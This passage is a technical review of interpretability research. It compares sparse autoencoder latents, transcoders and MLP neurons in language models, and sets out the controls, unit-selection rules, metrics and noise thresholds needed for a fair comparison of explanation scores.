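Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders beat neurons at every activation threshold. Arora and colleagues point out that this comparison selected neurons by activation size and did not apply the study's own attribution method to them. A neuron with a small activation can matter a lot if the output is sensitive to it. But the two studies' results don't contradict each other, because attribution selects neurons for one behaviour, while a threshold tests whether the active neurons can replace the MLP on ordinary text.

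*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* also tests replacements for MLPs, using Gemma 3 4B. Keeping only the largest neuron activations badly distorts the MLP's output, so Shabalin and Piotrowski added a small correction, a linear map trained in each layer. The model's predictions were then closer to the original model's than with transcoders, as measured by KL divergence, although the neurons still reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately.

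This suggests that part of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on predictions. But training the map partly to reduce KL divergence gave the neurons an advantage on that measure. A fairer comparison would fine-tune the transcoders the same way. Google's transcoders did better than equally sparse neurons on another measure, which estimates how much of a prediction a set of units accounts for. Transcoders with a top-k rule did not do better than the neurons on this measure.

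### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues tested whether neuron circuits can also be understood by studying how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to connect Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had already used a cross-layer transcoder to trace this reasoning in another model.

The automatic method found 257 neurons with high attribution scores. Arora and colleagues then picked 23 by hand because their descriptions, written by Choi and colleagues' system, were particularly meaningful. The 23 neurons fell into six groups that matched those in the Anthropic study: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, saying a capital and saying "Austin". Arora and colleagues had also excluded 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every task, reasoning that neurons which are always active provide little information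 about a specific task.

The 23 selected neurons are 9% of the circuit, and we can't infer from their clear descriptions how readable the other 234 are. Knowing the earlier groups may also have influenced which neurons seemed meaningful, so the match between the two studies is weaker evidence than if an automatic method had formed the groups.

Steering is a separate check, because a neuron with a suitable description could still have no effect. Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except the group for states. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name capitals of other states. Steering similar-sized groups from the other 234 neurons would show whether the chosen ones are unusual.

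One neuron, described as responding to "is" in statements about state capitals, had a consistent effect across 50 questions about state capitals. Scaling its activation could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of them. The 2023 study of GPT-2 XL found no single neuron with an effect like this, but it used a different model and swapped activations instead of scaling them.

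The case study therefore shows that some neurons with clear descriptions take part in the reasoning as those descriptions suggest, but not that a person could understand the whole circuit. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons to interpret easily.

### Small circuits and unclear units

Even a very small circuit may consist of units with poor descriptions. Arora and colleagues also examined 10,000 addition problems and looked for neurons whose attribution scores depend on the last digit of the sum. One neuron separated sums ending in 1 from all others almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999), but its automatically generated description was about the word "and" before lists.

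Searching many neurons for a pattern can produce matches by chance, so they also looked for neurons that track the remainder after division by other numbers. For 3, 7 and 9, which share no factor with 10, the AUROCs stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. The last-digit neurons therefore seem to have a real role in addition, and "the sum ends in 1" describes that role precisely. The automatic description missed this role because the explanation procedure described the text that activates the neuron most strongly, not what the neuron contributes to a sum.

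In other cases, the neuron itself is hard to describe. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced how Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red". In layer 22, they found three neurons that each respond to several unrelated things, and no neuron specifically for red. Some of the transcoder's latents combined two to four neurons and responded more cleanly to the colour.

They also compared neurons and transcoder latents more broadly, using Anthropic's sorting test. Neurons did about as well as latents on their strongest activations but worse on examples from the whole activation range. A neuron can therefore be a useful part of a small circuit for one task while its other activations mean something else.

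## What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A gap in scores between latents and neurons has several possible causes. An experiment can separate them if it changes one and holds the rest fixed. Each cause has a control, but every control leaves some question unanswered, and some also change causes they should hold fixed.

### What each control can and cannot do

The scorer may be answering from cues in the test passages instead of using the explanation. A researcher can check this by giving each unit an explanation written for another unit and scoring it on the same passages. The difference between this score and the score for the unit's own explanation is what the right explanation adds. Colin and colleagues used uninformative images for the same purpose when they tested people. Swapping explanations won't detect one that is too broad, because "the word *return*" still does far better than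 a random explanation. It can also understate what explanations add when many units share a label, since some units then receive a correct explanation by accident.

Firing rate needs a different control. We can pair each latent with a random direction d and choose a threshold θ so that

P(d · x > θ) = ρ,

where ρ is the latent's own firing rate. If the latents still score higher, rarity alone can't be the reason. Chanin ran a simpler version on an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, using a single threshold for all 16,384 random directions. About 125 units were active per token in both cases, and the latents scored 0.790 against 0.694 for the random units. But a single threshold equalises only the average rate, so some random units may fire much more often than others. Random directions are also not empty of meaning, since the texts at the far end of one often share a theme. Beating them shows that the learned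 directions are better than arbitrary ones, but not whether the network or the text made them so.

Comparing latents with sparsified neurons tests whether latents outperform the network's own units when both are sparse. The neurons have to come from a privileged basis, a choice that Arora and colleagues showed matters greatly for circuits. Keeping only the k largest activations (top-k) changes the neuron being explained, because the score then covers it only when it is in the top k. A fixed threshold for each neuron avoids this dependence on other neurons but still deletes weak activations. With either method, the researcher should report how well the model predicts text using only the activations that remain.

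Matching two models on one property can also make them differ on another. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse language model whose neurons scored 0.26 higher than those of an ordinary model that predicts text about as well, but only 0.20 higher than those of an ordinary model with equally wide MLPs. With 100 neurons per model, the confidence intervals of the two baselines overlap, so the choice of baseline may matter less than these figures suggest.

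An untrained network has no learned computation but still carries the structure of the text, so it needs the noise control too. Comparing the trained network with the random one isolates the effect of training, and comparing the random one with the noise control isolates the effect of the text. The random weights should also have a realistic scale. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs on the trained network were more like SAEs on networks with weights re-randomised at the trained scale than like SAEs on the model's initial weights. They scored latents but not neurons, so they didn't measure the gap between the two in a random language model.

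A partly random dictionary, with one part frozen at random values and the rest trained, shows how much of a score depends on learning the frozen part. Which part to freeze depends on the test. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder directions among its latents, the explanation score stayed at 0.790, while the score for editing facts fell from 0.697 to 0.290, so only freezing the encoder tests an explanation score. A high score for this baseline doesn't show that the network has no features to find, because the trained parts can compensate for the frozen one, and even a frozen encoder takes a trained network's activations as input.

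Finally, both bases should get equal effort, meaning the same explainer, the same number of example passages and the same number of attempts at an explanation. Attempts can be equal per unit or per layer. A layer of Gemma 2 9B has 14,336 MLP neurons, and one of its SAEs has 131,072 latents. With the same budget per unit, the SAE gets about nine times as many calls to the explainer. With the same budget per layer, each neuron gets about nine times as many attempts as each latent. The first suits a question about typical units, and the second suits a question about which basis lets us understand a layer with the least effort. Neither makes up for years of tuning methods on one kind of unit. The gap between neurons and SAE latents in circuits closed only when Arora and colleagues changed the attribution method, and nobody can rule out a similar improvement in explanations.

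### Two bases, two procedures and two networks

Suppose we score latents and neurons under two procedures, an easy one with random negatives and a strict one with near-miss negatives. We then repeat both on a network with random weights. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Network | Procedure | Latents | Neurons | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Easy | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Trained | Strict | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
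| Random | Easy | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Random | Strict | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.04 |

In the trained network, the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.07 when the procedure becomes strict. The difference between the gaps is the interaction:

(0.90 − 0.70) − (0.75 − 0.68) = 0.13.

If a score were the sum of a contribution from the basis and one from the procedure, switching procedures would change the scores of latents and neurons by the same amount. Here the latents lose 0.15 under the strict procedure and the neurons only 0.02, so the easy procedure favours latents. This could be because tests with random negatives often fail to detect that an explanation is too broad when the unit fires rarely.

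The gap is 0.07 under this strict procedure but might be 0.03 or 0.10 under another, so we can't attribute 65% of the original gap to the procedure and 35% to the basis. An interaction can also appear because a harder test moves all scores towards chance. Under the strict procedure, the neurons' advantage over chance (0.5) falls from 0.20 to 0.18, a loss of 10%. If the latents had lost the same share, they would score 0.86. They score 0.75, so a proportional move towards chance doesn't explain the result.

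Subtracting the random network's gap from the trained network's leaves 0.07 − 0.04 = 0.03 under the strict procedure and 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04 under the easy one. The gap itself is much larger under the easy procedure, but the amount training adds to it is nearly the same under both. In this example, the easy procedure favors latents by similar amounts in both networks, so most of its bias cancels.

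Under the strict procedure, training raised the latents' score by 0.09 and the neurons' by 0.06, so the remainder of 0.03 is how much training widened the latents' lead. It does not measure how much the network learned. If training had raised both scores by 0.09, the remainder would be 0 even though training had clearly affected both bases. The 0.04 we subtracted is not a measurement error, since latents in a random network can respond quite reliably to real words. Latents in a trained network can earn the same score by responding to something more abstract.

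### Choosing which units to score

An average score depends on which units it includes. Many SAE latents fire too rarely to test, while almost every neuron fires often enough. Excluding the rare latents can make little difference. Korznikov and colleagues left out latents that fire on less than one token in a million, which removed only 0.1% of latents in fully trained SAEs and 1% in SAEs with frozen encoders. But when van der Ben and colleagues required ten activating examples per latent, the number they could score on the language model Apertus-8B fell by 51%, so an average over the remaining latents is weak evidence about the dictionary as a whole.

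Other filters are less obvious. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) discards latents that fire only in their most strongly activating positions, because they leave no weaker examples for the test. *ScopeSAE* (2026) samples 100 latents from a pool already filtered for activation and number of contexts, and describes that pool as interpretable. Such a filter can be reasonable for comparing SAEs, but a comparison with neurons would have to apply the same filter to both.

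The same rule can affect two bases differently. If we exclude every unit that fires on more than 10% of tokens, we may lose a few latents but most of the neurons, and the remaining neurons will be unusual. Matching units by firing rate can also produce an unrepresentative sample. Jedryszek and Crook first compared their most and least stable protein latents at equal firing rates and found no difference in interpretability, but the matching had limited both groups to high firing rates, where almost no latent was clearly interpretable. A broader sample did show a relationship between stability and interpretability, though partly because latents for single amino acids were stable and interpretable by construction. It is safer to match units across the whole range of firing rates and report the gap between the bases separately for each part of the range.

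Dropping units after scoring them can reverse a result. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its method produces more high-scoring and more low-scoring features than competing methods, and that the method has the highest average score in most cases once some low-scoring features are removed. Suppose method A has 60 units that score 0.90 and 40 that score 0.40, while all 100 of method B's units score 0.75. B leads by 0.75 to 0.70 on all units, but A leads by 0.90 to 0.75 on the best 60. Either comparison is legitimate if the researcher chooses it in advance.

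A dictionary from a single training run is also just one sample of the many that training could produce. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) finds that latents that reappear in more runs score higher on average, although many that appear in only one run also score well.

After choosing the units, the researcher has to weight them. The general form is

S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

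where sᵢ is the score of unit i. Setting every w to 1 gives the plain average. We can also weight by activation, but raw activations are a poor choice. We can double a neuron's activation and halve its outgoing weights without changing anything the network computes. A better weight is the average size of the activation multiplied by the length of the vector that the unit writes to the layer's output.

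Weighting by importance can also let a few unusual units determine the score. In the middle layers of many language models, a single direction carries most of the variance, and SAEs reconstruct it from a different set of latents in each training run. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, these latents make up about 1% of live latents but 2 to 66 times that share of total importance, measured by the damage from removing them. In the worst-affected models, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. A score weighted by importance would thus mostly describe latents that another run would replace. The paper's remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards, or to leave the latents aligned with it out of the ranking.

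A dictionary also fails to reconstruct part of the layer, and no latent's score covers that part. Suppose the weighted score is 0.80 and the latents account for 70% of the layer's activity. If we score the remaining 30% at chance (0.5), the overall score falls to 0.7 · 0.80 + 0.3 · 0.5 = 0.71. The dominant direction can hide this loss too. One SAE for the language model Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

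### How small a difference can be trusted

Chanin's threshold of 0.016 for SAEBench's automated interpretability test, from an audit published in May 2026, rests on five runs with one SAE. The scores averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation s of 0.004. At the 95% level, the smallest reliable difference between two single runs is

t · √2 · s ≈ 2.78 · 1.41 · 0.004 ≈ 0.016.

The multiplier t is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s. By the audit's formula, averaging three runs of each SAE would lower the threshold to about 2.3s, or 0.009. The 1.6s stated in the audit's text doesn't follow from that formula. An interaction like the one in the invented example combines four scores instead of two, so its threshold is √2 times as large, about 0.022 for single runs.

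The thresholds may look small because the scale is compressed. On Karvonen and colleagues' test, always answering "no" earns about 0.71 for a rare latent. Chanin's random directions scored about the same, so a useless explanation gets around 0.7, not 0.5.

Repeating the evaluation also doesn't capture the noise from training, so Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design, differing in a single setting, with three random starts each. Differences between variants accounted for 16% of the variance in interpretability scores, retraining for 11%, and fluctuations between checkpoints of the same run for 72%. Chanin treats a share of 10% to 20% from differences between variants as weak evidence of a real difference. The best variant was not the same for all three starts, so the metric did not reliably separate these similar SAEs. Even among four SAEs that differed in architecture and sparsity,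 the spread in scores was only 1.8 times the fluctuation during training.

Chanin still recommends reporting the test and calls it reliable for almost any plausible comparison of single runs. That claim is too strong for comparisons between variants of one SAE design. It is reasonable for comparing latents with neurons if the noise is similar there, because the gap in Gemma was at least 0.11 even against sparsified neurons.

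A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked some of the other tests on synthetic activations built from 16,384 known feature directions, where one can calculate how many features an SAE has recovered. Explanation scores can't be checked this way because the activations don't come from text, so the explainer would have no passages to read, and the features are random directions with no meaning to describe. Chess networks might offer a partial substitute, since they have both transcripts and known board positions.

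### Where the recommended protocols conflict

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training three partly random dictionaries beside any new SAE, with the same data and settings and several random starts where possible. Heap and colleagues recommend random networks and a measure of how abstract the latents are. These proposals complement each other, because one randomises the dictionary and the other the network. Van der Ben and colleagues would instead vary the explanation procedure. Their Stability Check repeats the evaluation with, for instance, new random draws of examples, and computes

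ICC = between-unit variance / (between-unit variance + within-unit variance).

An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) below 0.5 means that more of the variation in scores comes from differences between runs than from differences between units. A second check is whether the top-scoring units stay the same across runs. The reporting checklist covers the corpus, the sampling method, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability.

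Under new draws, every metric they tested had an ICC below 0.5. This result and Chanin's steady averages can both be right, because averaging reduces the noise in individual scores. If each latent's score varied independently by 0.1 between runs, an average over 1,000 latents would vary by only 0.003. So a comparison of two bases' average scores can be reliable even when individual scores are too noisy to identify the ten most interpretable latents.

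Van der Ben and colleagues also found that, across three kinds of SAE, choices in the procedure account for more variance than architecture does. They didn't compare latents with neurons, so the result doesn't show that the procedure matters more than the basis. It is mainly a reason not to compare scores from different papers. The average simulation score for one SAE ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four corpora, a spread as large as many reported gaps between bases. If both bases go through the same procedure, a change that raises all scores equally leaves the gap between them the same. The procedure can distort the comparison only if it affects one basis more than the other.

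The conflict over fuzzing is more direct. Heap and colleagues use it for their main results, while van der Ben and colleagues call it unreliable under every change they tried. When the explanations were only rephrased, fuzzing had an ICC of about 0.25, compared with 0.82 to 0.93 for detection. This doesn't overturn the finding about random networks, which concerns averages and also appeared with detection, but it is a good reason to report detection alongside fuzzing.

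Van der Ben and colleagues' most stable metric is detection, which they measure by AUROC. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) advise against using AUROC alone. They require a metric's score to fall when someone deletes half of the correct labels for a concept or adds wrong ones. Only five of 18 metrics pass: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. AUROC fails, and so does correlation when computed on a mixture of top and random examples.

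For example, suppose a unit fires in 0.1% of passages, and its explanation accepts those passages plus an equal number of others. With yes-or-no answers, the AUROC is 0.9995, while F1 is 0.67. False positives lower F1 much more here, but F1 is biased towards common units, whereas AUROC is biased towards rare ones. If an explanation accepts every activating passage and 1% of the rest, F1 is 0.96 for a unit that fires in 10% of passages and 0.17 for one that fires in 0.1%. Changing the metric therefore doesn't remove the need to match firing rates.

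Researchers also disagree about what a high score for a null model proves. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tests metrics on labelled images, using an untrained SAE and random activations, and requires a good metric to give both low scores. Only the measures the paper proposes pass. The requirement is sound for random activations, because they contain nothing to find. It is harder to justify for an untrained SAE that reads a trained network, since some of the SAE's random directions may respond to a real pattern. A metric that detects the pattern isn't broken, even though its score is no evidence of dictionary learning.

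The last conflict is over how to sample latents. Korznikov and colleagues and SAEBench draw them at random. To reduce noise, Chanin proposes replacing random draws with reproducible selections that carry over between training runs. But latents that recur across runs tend to score higher, so such a selection could make a dictionary look better than it is. This bias may be acceptable when comparing two SAEs. For comparing an SAE with neurons, which need no matching between dictionaries, a random draw from each basis is fairer.

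### Table of controls

| Possible cause of the gap | Control | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cues in the test passages | Shuffled explanations | Whether the explanations are too broad |
| Low firing rate | Random directions, each with a matched firing rate | Whether the network or the text shaped the learned directions |
| Sparsity of the latents | Sparsified neurons in a privileged basis | How the original, unsparsified neurons would score |
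| Structure of the text | Untrained network, plus a version with new random vectors for every word | Whether equal scores hide different kinds of latents |
| Training of the dictionary | Dictionary with a frozen encoder, or a frozen decoder for causal tests | How far the trained parts compensate |
| Better explanations for one basis | Equal effort per unit or per layer | Whether a better method exists for the other basis |
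| Choice and weighting of units | One rule fixed in advance, with the excluded share and both averages reported | How the excluded units would score |
| Chance | Repeated evaluations and several training runs | Whether the score measures the right thing |
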